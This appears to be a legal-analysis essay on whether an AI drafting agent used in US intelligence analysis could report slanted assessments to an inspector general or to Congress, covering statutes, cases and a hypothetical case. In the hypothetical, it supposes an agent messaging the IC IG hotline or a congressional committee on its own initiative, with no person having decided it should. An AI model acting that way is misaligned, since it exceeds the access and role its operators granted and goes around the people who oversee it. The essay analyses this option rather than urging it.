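# Can an AI System Report Slanted Intelligence to an Inspector General or to Congress?

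## Inspectors general, the intelligence committees and the AI analyst

In the United States, an employee of an intelligence agency can report serious wrongdoing to an inspector general and, through the inspector general, to two committees of Congress, without breaking the rules on secret information. Congress wrote this procedure in 1998 for human employees of the government and its contractors. Intelligence agencies have since begun to use artificial intelligence to draft and check their assessments. An AI system may therefore be the first to detect that someone has slanted an assessment to support a policy, and it is unclear what, if anything, the law allows it to do in response.

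### Inspectors general

An inspector general oversees a government agency from within. The office audits accounts, inspects programmes, investigates complaints and recommends corrections, and it reports to both the head of the agency and Congress. Its power is mostly to investigate and report. An inspector general who concludes that an intelligence assessment is dishonest can tell the agency head and Congress, but has no general authority to rewrite the assessment or order its withdrawal.

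The US intelligence community consists of 18 agencies and offices, which the law calls elements, and 12 inspectors general oversee them. The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (IC IG) has the broadest remit. Before 2010, each agency had its own inspector general and nobody could examine a problem that ran across several agencies, according to the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026). Congress created the IC IG that year to examine such problems. The office sits within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and covers the programmes for which the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), the head of the intelligence community, is responsible. The office estimates that these involve about 120,000 people and roughly $100 billion in spending. The current DNI is Jay Clayton, whom the Senate confirmed in July 2026, according to CBS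 News' *Senate confirms Jay Clayton as Trump's next intelligence chief* (2026).

The IC IG is only partly independent. The President appoints the inspector general with the Senate's consent and must choose without regard to party. Under the statute, as published on GovInfo, only the President can remove the inspector general, and must send the two intelligence committees detailed reasons 30 days beforehand. But the same statute puts the IC IG under the DNI's general supervision. The DNI can halt an investigation to protect vital national security interests, and must then explain why to the committees within seven days.

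The IC IG's access to evidence is also weaker in practice than in law. The law entitles the IC IG to see any relevant record, and high classification alone does not justify a refusal. But the office complained in its 2026 report that it has no technical means of reaching most records held outside ODNI. It often has to request them through staff who may be close to the people under investigation or work for them. This is a real problem for a complaint about a doctored assessment, because the earlier drafts and the omitted evidence would be on the agency's systems.

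The other inspectors general each cover a particular agency or department. The CIA has its own, under a separate statute whose text on GovInfo requires the inspector general to keep both intelligence committees informed of significant problems. Employees of the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Department's agencies for spy satellites and for maps and imagery can go to the department's inspector general. Those four agencies also have their own inspectors general, who can take a complaint on the department's behalf and must forward it to the department's inspector general within seven days. FBI employees can go to the Justice Department's inspector general. Under the statute on GovInfo, the IC IG takes complaints from employees of every element of the intelligence community, so most intelligence employees have at least two inspectors general to choose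 from.

When two inspectors general could both take a matter, the law requires them to decide quickly which one will. In a 2026 report, the IC IG describes this arrangement as often inadequate and asks Congress for the power to set binding procedures.

### The intelligence committees

Two committees of Congress supervise the intelligence agencies, mostly in closed session: the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence in the House and the Select Committee on Intelligence in the Senate. They receive the inspectors general's findings, question officials, and write the yearly bills that authorize intelligence programmes. According to ExecutiveGov, the House committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 would put much more money into advanced AI models for intelligence collection and cyber operations, and create a chief AI officer for the intelligence community. It would also forbid agencies to hide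 financial information from the committees and give the IC IG new law enforcement powers, which the office had requested.

The intelligence committees get most of their information about the agencies from the agencies themselves. In 1998, Congress noted that the lack of a protected route for whistleblowers may have kept the committees from getting information they needed for oversight. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine 2024), a history written for the Congressional Research Service, quotes that finding as background to the law.

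Pressure on analysts is also a current political issue. Representative Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, told Reuters that there was "absolutely evidence" of analysts hesitating to write on topics they thought might be controversial, in an interview carried by the Jerusalem Post (*US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*). This is one politician's account of the other party's administration, and hesitating to write is different from altering what someone else has written. Still, it suggests that some people in Congress would be interested in a complaint about slanted analysis.

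### How a complaint reaches Congress

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 set up the procedure, which now lives in three statutes: one for the CIA's inspector general, one for the IC IG, and one for inspectors general of intelligence elements more generally. The steps are close to identical. For the IC IG they run as follows, in the current text that PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* reproduces:

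1. An employee submits a written complaint about an "urgent concern", the statute's term for certain serious problems in intelligence activities. If writing is not feasible, the inspector general's office makes a written record of what the employee reports aloud and treats that as the complaint.
2. The employee confirms to the inspector general that he or she intends to report the matter to Congress.
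3. The inspector general has 14 calendar days from that confirmation to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
4. The inspector general sends the complaint, with notice of the decision, to the head of the agency. For the IC IG, this means the DNI.
5. The DNI has seven calendar days to forward everything to the two intelligence committees, with any comments he wants to add.

The inspector general must tell the employee about each action within three days of taking it. No court can review the decisions of the inspector general or the DNI. The employee may go directly to the committees only if the inspector general does not find the complaint credible or fails to pass it on accurately, and only under conditions meant to protect classified information.

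The second step is easy to miss, partly because older guides lack it. Until December 2024, the 14-day period began when the complaint arrived. DeVine, writing in March 2024, and ODNI's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* both describe that earlier procedure. Under the amended law, the period begins only when the employee confirms the intention to tell Congress. If the employee drops that intention, the process ends. The IC IG stopped work on one recent urgent-concern complaint for that reason, though it continued to examine the allegations under its other powers.

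Before weighing credibility, the IC IG must decide whether the complaint meets the definition of an urgent concern, a step the list above omits. Within the executive branch, only the inspector general can make that decision. A complaint that doesn't meet the definition can't continue through this procedure, but the office may still look into it by other means.

The law and the office's practice seem to differ at the fourth step. On a plain reading of the amended text, every complaint goes to the DNI once the inspector general has ruled on its credibility, whatever the ruling. The flow chart in the IC IG's 2026 report shows only apparently credible complaints going to the DNI. According to the chart, an employee whose complaint does not appear credible can still take it to the committees through the inspector general's office.

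Under the general statute, an agency head who has a conflict of interest, for example because the complaint is about them, can return the complaint to the inspector general, who then sends it to the DNI instead (and, for a Defense Department agency, to the Secretary of Defense too). PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* shows this rule in force in September 2026. The IC IG's own statute has no such provision, so the IC IG sends a complaint about the DNI to the DNI.

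Few complaints reach the intelligence committees through the urgent-concern procedure. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the IC IG's hotline handled 1,177 new contacts, including 318 complaints and seven submissions under that procedure. None of the seven reached the committees that way. The inspector general found that three did not meet the definition of an urgent concern and two came from people the statute did not cover. One complainant withdrew, and one case remained open. Seven cases are too few to show whether the screening is too strict or the complaints were weak. Most people who contact the office do not use this procedure. The office's filing page offers a separate form for ordinary reports of fraud, waste, abuse or mismanagement, which have no fixed timetable for reaching Congress.

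Even when the procedure works, the two deadlines add up to three weeks from the employee's confirmation. The procedure does not hold back a disputed assessment in the meantime, so a president could read it and act on it before either committee learned that anyone had objected.

### AI in intelligence analysis

In a speech on 9 April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that the agency would build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software. They would "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards", which are the profession's rules on matters such as sourcing and objectivity. They would also sort incoming material and flag trends for people to review. Ellis added that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA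 employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

It is not entirely clear how much people contributed to that first report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described it as the work of AI with no human involvement, a stronger description than Defense One's. Semafor also reported that the CIA would have AI coworkers in all of its analytic platforms within two years. If Semafor's description of the report is right, there may be no one who knows what the first version of such an assessment contained, whereas a human drafter would be a natural witness if a superior changed it.

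*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. Fluent prose would presumably also make it harder to spot a judgment that had been tampered with, since a sentence can overstate the evidence and still be well written.

A system that only writes text could do everything Ellis promised for the near term. It would respond to requests, and a person would decide whether to use the text, send it on or discard it. Within a decade, Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents and the agency to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

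An agentic AI system usually has the same kind of language model at its core, but engineers have connected the model to other software so that its output can trigger actions, such as searching a database, opening a file, editing a shared draft or sending a message. The system works in a loop, picking a step towards its objective, carrying it out and using the result to pick the next, with or without a person approving each step.

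The same model can therefore be limited to writing text in one office and act as an agent in another, depending on the tools and permissions administrators give it. On a classified network, a system that can't send messages can only put a warning in its reply, while one with access to classified email would be technically able to reach the IC IG's hotline, which accepts reports that way.

### A running case

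In a hypothetical case, an intelligence agency runs an AI drafting agent on a classified network. An analyst, the agent's user, asks it to assess whether a foreign state has resumed a weapons programme. The agent draws on reporting from three compartments, which are subsets of classified information open only to people the government has specifically admitted to them, whatever their general clearance. Not everyone who will handle the assessment has been admitted to all three.

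Most of the reporting suggests that the programme has restarted, but one report suggests otherwise. The agent concludes in its draft that the state has probably resumed work, and it marks the judgment "low confidence", a label that indicates the quality of the underlying evidence. A senior official then instructs the agent to drop the contrary report and change "low confidence" to "high confidence", although no new intelligence has come in. Readers of the finished version would see a firm judgment and no sign that the evidence conflicted.

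This appears to be slanted analysis, meaning an assessment whose judgments, confidence levels or evidence someone has altered to suit a preferred policy or audience. An agent that also compares drafts against tradecraft standards, as Ellis described, could well flag the mismatch as part of its normal work. It could not determine the official's reason from the instruction alone. The official may have learned, through a channel the agent cannot access, that the source of the contrary report is a fabricator. Leaving the report out would then be sound editing, but the fabrication would not obviously justify raising the confidence level from low to high.

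Instead of simply complying, the agent might tell the analyst using it, in a reply or a comment on the draft, that the change removes contrary evidence and that the confidence level no longer matches what remains. The warning stays on the system where the draft already is, and the analyst decides what to do next. If the analyst looks into the matter and files a complaint in his or her own name, that is human adoption, and the procedure is the same as for any other employee.

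The agent might instead message the IC IG's hotline without any person having decided that it should. The procedure fits such a machine report badly, because the statute describes an employee who submits a complaint and then confirms an intention to tell Congress, and the 14 days run from that confirmation.

The agent might instead contact one of the intelligence committees. To do that, it would need a connection outside the executive branch, which an agency has little reason to give a drafting tool. The message would also reach the committee without the inspector general or the DNI having seen it, though even a human employee has to go to the inspector general first.

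## When slanted analysis is a reportable concern

A complaint about slanted analysis can go through the protected procedure only if it describes an "urgent concern". The definition covers serious wrongdoing in intelligence work, whether or not the matter is urgent. It excludes many complaints, including three of the seven that the IC IG recently handled under the procedure.

Apart from a provision on reprisals, the definition of an urgent concern covers the wrongdoing, not who noticed it. An edit that would be an urgent concern if an analyst noticed it would still be one if an AI agent did, even if the agent could do nothing about it.

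### What the definition requires

The IC IG's statute, as printed in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, lists three kinds of urgent concern: a serious problem in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress about such an activity (or wilfully withholding information about it from Congress), and reprisal against an employee for reporting an urgent concern. Only the first two are relevant here, because reprisal may follow a complaint about slanting but isn't itself slanting.

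A complaint about a serious problem must meet several conditions. The first is that the problem be "serious or flagrant", terms the statute doesn't define. In ordinary usage a serious problem has grave consequences and a flagrant one is blatant, so a blatant alteration might qualify even if it had little effect. A neighbouring provision requires the inspector general to tell the DNI immediately about "particularly serious or flagrant" problems, so Congress presumably meant the phrase without "particularly" to cover somewhat lesser ones. The inspector general still has a lot of discretion in deciding which problems qualify.

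Reportable wrongdoing includes violations of law or of an executive order, as well as an "abuse", a "deficiency" or a "problem". So a complainant who can show that an official badly distorted an assessment doesn't need to identify a law the official broke.

The problem must also relate to the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, interpreted this condition narrowly in *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019). The opinion dealt with a complaint that President Trump had pressed a foreign leader to help his re-election campaign. The inspector general at the time thought this was an urgent concern. The office disagreed, reasoning that the President is not a member of the intelligence community and that the alleged misconduct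 did not arise from any intelligence activity. In its view, the inspector general is there to "watch the watchers" and should not investigate foreign threats as such.

Writing an assessment is probably an intelligence activity even on this narrow reading. The opinion mentions intelligence-gathering, counterintelligence and intelligence operations, but not analysis. However, it also relies on Executive Order 12333, the general order on intelligence, which defines intelligence activities as everything the order authorizes the agencies to do, and a large part of that is analysis. A senior agency official who doctors an assessment would therefore seem to be covered. A White House aide who demanded the same change would be a harder case, although the aide's pressure, unlike the President's phone call, would at least have affected an intelligence product.

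Congress has loosened the wording since the office wrote its opinion. An amendment of December 2022 removed the requirements that the activity fall within the DNI's "responsibility and authority" and involve classified information. Now the activity must be one of the federal government's, and the problem must be a matter of national security. Some of the office's argument rested on the deleted words, but its central point rested on the remaining requirement that a complaint concern the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity.

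Finally, the problem must not be "a difference of opinion concerning public policy matters". This excludes disagreements about policy, such as whether the United States should impose sanctions on a country, but not disagreements about facts, such as whether that country has restarted a weapons programme, even when the answer is uncertain. An honest disagreement among analysts about the facts would still normally fail the definition, because there is nothing seriously wrong with analysts disagreeing.

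The conditions for false statements to Congress are easier to meet in some respects. The statement has to concern a material fact about the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity, but the complainant doesn't have to show that it was serious or flagrant, and the exclusion for policy disagreements doesn't apply. A doctored assessment that only the President reads is not a false statement to Congress, though keeping the accurate version from the committees might amount to wilful withholding.

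Oddly, the statute requires wilfulness for withholding but doesn't mention it for false statements. Under a literal reading, a briefer who passed on an inflated confidence level in good faith would have created an urgent concern, though an inspector general might not read the statute so literally.

### Why two statutes print different definitions

Section 416 of title 5, the general statute for intelligence inspectors general, still requires an intelligence activity "involving classified information" in the text that PolicyRisk published in September 2026. The IC IG's own statute, section 3033 of title 50, has the newer phrase about national security. On paper, a seriously slanted but unclassified assessment could therefore be an urgent concern under section 3033 but not under section 416.

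This is an accident of how Congress reorganized the statute book. On 23 December 2022, it enacted the newer wording for both statutes. Four days later, it restated the Inspector General Act, moving it into title 5 and giving section 416 its present number. The restatement replaced the law as it stood on 19 October 2021, so it reproduced the superseded definition.

The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 117–286* (2022), which contains the restatement, treats any amendment to the old act after the 2021 cutoff as an amendment to the restated version. The national security wording is therefore the law under both sections, although it appears only in the text of section 3033. An official who rejected a complaint under section 416 because the assessment was unclassified would be relying on words that no longer apply.

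A U.S. House bill, *H.R. 4465* (2025), would fix the printed text by putting the newer definition into section 416, and it expressly leaves the meaning of existing law unchanged. The House passed it by voice vote on 31 August 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee two weeks later, according to the bill tracker Legilist.

Before the 2022 amendment, only the IC IG's statute, section 3033, limited urgent concerns to activities under the DNI's authority. The Office of Legal Counsel explained that the general statute lacked this limit because it applied to several inspectors general. The amendment removed the limit, so the two statutes' definitions of a serious problem now match in substance.

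### The rules on objective analysis

Neither statute mentions slanted analysis by name. To show that an edit is a "deficiency" or an "abuse", a complainant needs a standard to measure it against, and the obvious one is Intelligence Community Directive 203. The DNI's office issued the directive in 2007 and revised it in 2015. It requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine tradecraft standards, including standards for describing sources and considering alternative explanations.

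The directive distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgment. In the running case, "probably" expresses the likelihood, and "low confidence" describes the state of the evidence. The senior official changes only the confidence label, which leaves the estimate alone but misdescribes the evidence, and this would mislead readers who know the conventions more than those who don't.

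The directive builds on the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons. Under that act, national intelligence "should be" timely, objective and independent of political considerations. The act requires the DNI to assign someone to check whether finished assessments meet these standards. The DNI must also name someone analysts can go to with concerns about politicization, bias or a lack of objectivity.

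The analytic ombudsman can advise analysts, arbitrate between them and their managers, make recommendations and open inquiries. The 2004 act refers only to analysts in the DNI's office. Directive 203 extends the arrangement to the rest of the intelligence community and has each agency designate someone to handle concerns about slanted analysis internally.

Going to the ombudsman doesn't start the 14-day period for an urgent concern, and the ombudsman can't order anyone to correct an assessment. But the ombudsman can look at disputes that an inspector general might consider too small or too technical. In January 2021, Barry Zulauf, then the ombudsman, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that political considerations and worry about policymakers' reactions had delayed, distorted or obstructed analysis of foreign interference in the 2020 election. He faulted both officials and analysts, a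 situation that an inspector general looking for one culprit might have struggled to describe. Officials had misrepresented analysts' views on Russia, and some analysts working on China had held back because they disagreed with the administration's policies.

Breaking Directive 203 is probably not a "violation of law" under this definition. The DNI can issue and amend directives without Congress. The definition also lists executive orders separately from law, which suggests that "law" doesn't automatically include instructions from within the executive branch. The general federal whistleblower statute, by contrast, refers to violations of "any law, rule, or regulation". The Supreme Court relied on a similar difference in wording in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), when it held that disclosures "specifically prohibited by law" did not include those prohibited only by regulation.

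A complainant could reply that violating the directive also violates the 2004 act, which the directive carries out. But the act puts its firm duties on the DNI, who must appoint people to protect objectivity. It is much less clear that an official who slants one assessment has violated the act, under which intelligence "should be" objective. The argument that the official violated Executive Order 12333, one of the authorities for the directive, has a similar problem, because disobeying a rule made under an order is not obviously the same as violating the order.

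A bad enough breach of the directive can be a serious "problem", "abuse" or "deficiency" even if it doesn't break the law. But an allegation that an official broke the law is harder to dismiss than one that the official ignored guidance on tradecraft.

### Section 603 of the Senate's intelligence bill

Section 603 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (S. 4615, 2026) would add the standards to the National Security Act of 1947. It would apply to "all-source" products, meaning an intelligence agency's published assessments or updates that draw on more than one type of intelligence.

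Most of the content would be similar to Directive 203. An all-source product would have to draw on all relevant information available, explain the uncertainties behind its major judgments, including the analyst's confidence in their basis, and assess plausible alternatives. It could not be distorted to advocate a policy. Dropping the contrary report and raising the confidence level would conflict with several of these requirements.

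If Congress enacted the section, a complainant could call a breach of the standards a violation of law without relying on the argument above. The remaining dispute would be whether the violation was serious or flagrant. That condition would matter more than it does now, because some of the standards are minor. For example, products would have to use effective visuals "as appropriate", so an assessment that lacked a useful chart could technically break the law.

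At present, a DNI who finds Directive 203 inconvenient can rewrite it. Under section 603, the DNI and agency heads could add to the standards but not contradict or circumvent them. Agencies would also have to measure how well they followed the standards and use the results to inform Congress.

Most products would need a section explaining their tradecraft, which would make it harder to delete contrary evidence without leaving a trace. The exceptions are products of fewer than 300 words and those written for the President's Daily Brief, the classified summary that the President receives. The standards would still apply to the daily brief, but its readers, whose decisions someone might most want to influence, might not get the explanation.

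Three gaps in the section matter for the running case. The section defines a product as something an agency has published, so it is debatable whether an official who slants a draft has violated anything before publication. The agent draws on three compartments, but if all three held only intercepted communications, its assessment might not be all-source. Finally, the duty to be objective falls on "an analyst", and it is unclear how that duty would apply to an assessment that an AI agent drafted. Such an assessment would clearly have to comply with the ban on political distortion, because that ban applies to the product itself.

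Section 603 creates no penalty for slanting analysis and no new way to complain about it, and it doesn't mention the ombudsman. It was still a proposal on 5 August, when the Senate Intelligence Committee published its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The report describes section 603 as codifying Directive 203 and recommends that the Senate pass the bill. *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026) reports that the House committee had approved its own intelligence bill by late July. Both chambers have to agree on one text before section 603 can become law.

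### What happened to three complaints

Insiders have accused US officials of slanting intelligence several times in the past decade or so. Three cases give some idea of what happens to such complaints, though each involved different allegations, officials and investigators.

In 2015, analysts at US Central Command, the military headquarters responsible for the Middle East, complained to the Defense Department's inspector general that their superiors were changing assessments to make the campaign against Islamic State look more successful than it was. The investigation became public that August, and the inspector general published the results on 1 February 2017. Investigators did not substantiate the allegation that senior intelligence officials had falsified intelligence, or that they had deliberately distorted or suppressed it. They did find that many analysts believed this was happening,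 and they attributed that belief partly to poor management and communication.

A House Republican task force had been harsher. It concluded in August 2016 that Central Command's finished assessments were consistently more positive than events justified and more positive than other agencies' work. It also cited a survey in which 40 percent of the Central Command analysts who responded reported an attempt to distort or suppress intelligence in the previous year.

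Both conclusions could be right. A headquarters can produce overly optimistic assessments for years because its leaders favour certain sources or wear down analysts who disagree, without anyone falsifying a report. The task force was mainly judging the assessments, while the inspector general had to judge what particular officials had done and why. The inspector general's question is much harder to answer, and a complaint about a named official usually raises it.

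Brian Murphy's complaint had a more favourable result. Murphy ran the intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security until the department reassigned him in summer 2020. That September, he told the department's inspector general that the acting secretary, Chad Wolf, had ordered him to stop producing assessments of Russian election interference and to focus on China and Iran. He also alleged that Wolf had held up a report on Russian efforts to cast doubt on Joe Biden's mental health, because it made President Trump look bad. The department denied his allegations. The complaint also accused an earlier secretary of giving Congress false information about suspected terrorists at the southern border, an allegation that would fall under the provision on false statements.

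In an April 2022 report on the delayed Russia assessment, the inspector general concluded that department staff had changed the assessment's scope, apparently in part for political reasons. Wolf had repeatedly taken part in the review without a formal role and had delayed the assessment at least once. The inspector general also found that the office had failed to follow its own procedures and the intelligence community's standards, and had risked creating a perception of politicization. That wording was mild for fairly damning facts. The report came out about 19 months after Murphy complained and well over a year after the election that the assessment concerned.

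The remaining case concerns the January 2017 assessment that Russia had interfered in the 2016 presidential election. More than eight years later, in the summer of 2025, ODNI released the account of a former intelligence official who had objected to the judgment that Russia's government preferred Trump. According to the official, a superior pressed for agreement and said there was supporting intelligence that the official was not allowed to see. ODNI presented the official as a whistleblower whose attempts to raise the matter had failed for years. No inspector general appears to have published a finding on whether the judgment was slanted.

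Other reviews of the same assessment reached mixed conclusions. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2020 that the analysts it interviewed had felt no political pressure to reach particular conclusions. In 2025, a CIA review called the overall assessment defensible but criticized the agencies for rushing it. It also concluded that the CIA and FBI should not have expressed high confidence in the judgment that Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had aspired to help Trump win. The release served the administration's case against its predecessors, which is a reason to be cautious about ODNI's framing but isn't evidence that the official was wrong.

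The disputed access to intelligence in this case resembles the problem in the running case. "You would agree if you could see what I can see" may be an honest answer or a convenient one, and someone without access can't tell which. An AI agent outside the relevant compartment couldn't tell either.

These few prominent cases can't show how often complaints about slanting succeed, but they suggest that an inspector general can more easily establish that officials broke procedure than that they meant to deceive. None produced a published finding in time to affect the decisions the intelligence was meant to inform.

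### Four versions of the running case

Whether the senior official's edit is an urgent concern depends on what the official changes and who reads the result.

Suppose the official edits only for clarity, cutting a long paragraph about the contrary report to two sentences and moving the confidence label to the top of the page. A reader would still learn that the evidence conflicts and that confidence is low, so this is not an urgent concern. An AI agent that compared drafts mechanically might flag it anyway, because text about contrary evidence has disappeared. The useful test is whether the edits would change a reader's view of the evidence.

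Now suppose the official has read the same reporting as the agent, considers it stronger, and raises the confidence level, but keeps the contrary report and explains the change. The official may be mistaken, but there is no obvious deficiency in how the agency has handled the intelligence. The ombudsman would be a more natural place to take the dispute than an inspector general. Agencies can also disclose such disagreements to readers, as the published 2017 assessment did when it reported that the CIA and FBI had high confidence in the judgment about Putin's aspirations and the National Security Agency had only moderate confidence. The complaint would be stronger if the official concealed such a dissent.

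In the third version, the official removes a contrary report and leaves readers with the impression that all the reporting points the same way. This could well be an urgent concern, because suppressing intelligence for political reasons, as a 2025 complaint accused the then DNI of doing, is plausibly a serious abuse in an intelligence activity. But the inspector general would want to know how much the report mattered, whether the assessment had gone out, and why the official removed the report. If the source was a fabricator, the only fault may be that the official didn't explain the deletion. The problem would almost certainly be serious if the report was the best evidence available and the official removed it to help make the case for a military strike.

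Finally, suppose the official changes "low confidence" to "high confidence" knowing the evidence doesn't support the change, and the agency sends the assessment to the intelligence committees. This is the clearest of the four cases because it may qualify as both a serious problem and a false statement to Congress.

A confidence level partly describes the evidence, and here the official knows that the description is wrong. The official might reply that a confidence level is an opinion and can't be false, but that is a weak defense. US law already recognizes that opinions can mislead in other fields. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a case about what companies tell investors, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still be misleading if it leaves out important facts about its basis.

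A better objection is that the false statement has to relate to an intelligence activity, and the assessment is about a foreign country's weapons. The Office of Legal Counsel distinguished the agencies' conduct from the threats they study, and a false claim about a foreign programme could count as a claim about a threat. The complaint should therefore focus on what the committees were told about the agency's own work, which is that it had strong evidence when its evidence was weak. That statement is about an intelligence activity, and it would be false even if the foreign state had in fact resumed its programme.

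Deliberately lying to Congress can also be a crime. Under the IC IG's statute, the inspector general must promptly report allegations of federal crimes involving intelligence programmes to the Attorney General and send the DNI a copy.

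## Who counts as the complainant

The definition of an urgent concern doesn't depend on who notices it, but only certain people can use the procedure for reporting one. Of the seven urgent-concern submissions that the IC IG recently handled, two failed because the statute did not cover the people who sent them. The statute almost certainly doesn't cover an AI agent either. It covers some of the people who use, approve or maintain the agent, but some of them would have to take a further step before they could complain about what the agent had flagged.

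### "Employee" in the statutes

Section 3033 of title 50, the IC IG's statute, opens the procedure to employees of an element of the intelligence community, employees assigned or detailed to an element by another body, and employees of "a contractor to the intelligence community". The complainant must also be someone "who intends to report to Congress".

The section doesn't define "employee", except to include a former employee whose complaint relates to the period of employment. The later steps all refer to "the employee", but one provision lets an "individual" who has submitted a complaint tell the intelligence committees that the submission exists and when it was made. Congress seems to have assumed that complainants would be individuals. The wording isn't conclusive, because this provision covers complaints under any part of section 3033, and another part lets the IC IG receive complaints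 "from any person".

Civil service law defines an employee in section 2105 of title 5, printed in the U.S. Code's *The excepted service*. An employee is generally an individual who was appointed to the civil service by an authorized official, performs a federal function, and works under an authorized official's supervision. An AI drafting agent arguably comes close to meeting the last two conditions, since it helps to carry out a federal function and officials may supervise it more closely than they would a junior analyst. But nobody has appointed it to the civil service, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

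This definition applies only "for the purpose of this title", so it bears on section 416 of title 5 but doesn't govern section 3033, which is in title 50. Even under section 416, it can't fully define who is covered, because that section also covers contractors' staff, who aren't civil servants.

Congress has also used section 2105 to widen and narrow the definition of "employee." The section deems certain workers in the Naval Academy's laundry, tailor shop and barber shops to be employees, and it excludes Postal Service staff for most purposes. Congress could deem an AI agent to be an employee for the purpose of reporting wrongdoing, but it hasn't.

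When Congress leaves "employee" undefined, courts usually apply the common law of agency, as the Supreme Court did for pension law in *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992). They ask how much the hiring party controls the way the work is done, and also consider pay, benefits, the source of the tools and the length of the relationship. A federal agency controls its AI agent almost completely, but it also controls its office equipment, so control alone doesn't make the agent an employee. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that courts often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. It limits that statement to the time of writing, when agentic AI systems did not exist in their current form, so a court has some room to revisit it.

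### How courts read "individual" and "person"

The leading case on "individual" is the Supreme Court's *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012). The relatives of a US citizen who died in the custody of Palestinian intelligence officers sued the Palestinian Authority and the Palestine Liberation Organization. They sued under a law that allows suits against "an individual" who commits torture under a foreign nation's authority. The Court held that only a human being is an individual in that law. It relied on ordinary usage and on the Dictionary Act, which sets default meanings for words in federal statutes. Under that act, "person" includes corporations and other organizations "as well as individuals", so individuals must be different from organizations.

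The Court accepted that Congress can give "individual" a wider meaning, but wanted some indication that Congress had done so, such as an absurd result under the ordinary meaning. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Court had allowed a farmers' cooperative to sue under a provision for "any individual" harmed by the President's line-item veto, because it did not believe Congress meant to exclude every company.

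In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit applied the ordinary meaning of "individual" to AI. Stephen Thaler had filed two patent applications naming his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the court held that the word means a human being. According to the legal commentary site JD Supra, the judges relied on the Supreme Court's reading of "individual" and found the text unambiguous.

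Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture, listing another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as its author. He lost again in the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). This case is the closer parallel in one respect, because the Copyright Act doesn't define "author", just as section 3033 doesn't define "employee". The court looked at how the whole act uses the word. In the act, authors have lifespans, heirs, nationalities, signatures and intentions, while machines appear only as tools. The judges concluded that an author must be human, though they did not treat any one of these attributes as essential. They pointed out that married women in the nineteenth century could be authors even when the law did not let them own property.

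Thaler argued, among other things, that the Creativity Machine was his employee, which would have made him the picture's legal author under the rule for works made for hire. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument because a work made for hire needs a human creator too. The court did not have to decide whether software can be an employee, so the case supports a strict reading of section 3033 only by analogy.

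The full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case in May 2025. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court refused without comment to take it (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The refusal leaves the appeals court's decision in place but isn't a ruling on the merits (Hicks Johnson, *The Supreme Court Declines to Answer AI’s Authorship Question*).

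"Person" is wider than "individual", but it may not cover software. The Dictionary Act defines "person" to include individuals and various kinds of organization. The word "include" suggests that the list isn't complete, so a court could in theory add to it, but adding something that can't own property, make contracts or sue would be a big step.

### The argument against software as a complainant

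The case against treating the AI agent as the complainant can be set out in four premises:

1. Only an employee can start the urgent-concern procedure.
2. Every employee is an individual.
3. Every individual is a human being.
4. The agent is not a human being.

It follows that the agent can't start the procedure. Probably nobody will dispute that the agent isn't human, but there are arguments against each of the other premises.

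The statute says employees "may" report and doesn't forbid anyone else to, but this is only weak evidence that others can start the procedure. The procedure gives a named group special rights and puts the inspector general and the DNI under deadlines, and naming the group would be pointless if everyone had the same rights. Section 3033 also covers complaints from "any person" separately, without the same deadlines.

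The claim that every employee is an individual is easier to dispute, because section 3033 doesn't define "employee" and the definition in title 5 doesn't apply to it. But the missing definition is no reason to think that software qualifies, and the rest of the section suggests that it doesn't. One clause gives the inspector general access to "any employee", and the next gives access to records and "other materials". An inspector general examining the agent and its logs would surely rely on the clause about records. Other clauses protect an employee's identity unless the employee consents to disclosure, and allow an agency to dismiss an employee who doesn't cooperate. As in the copyright case, none of these clauses settles the matter alone, but together they describe a human workforce.

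The best argument against requiring an "individual" to be human relies on the exception for absurd results. Congress wanted the intelligence committees to learn about serious problems. An AI agent that wrote the first draft of an assessment may be the only "witness" to what a senior official changed, so refusing to hear from it could defeat the purpose of the law.

This reply probably fails, because excluding the agent doesn't make the procedure absurd. An employee who reads the agent's warning can still complain. In the torture case, the relatives made a similar argument from the law's purpose, saying that allowing suits only against individuals would leave many victims without a remedy. The Supreme Court acknowledged the problem but held that Congress was entitled to write a limited law.

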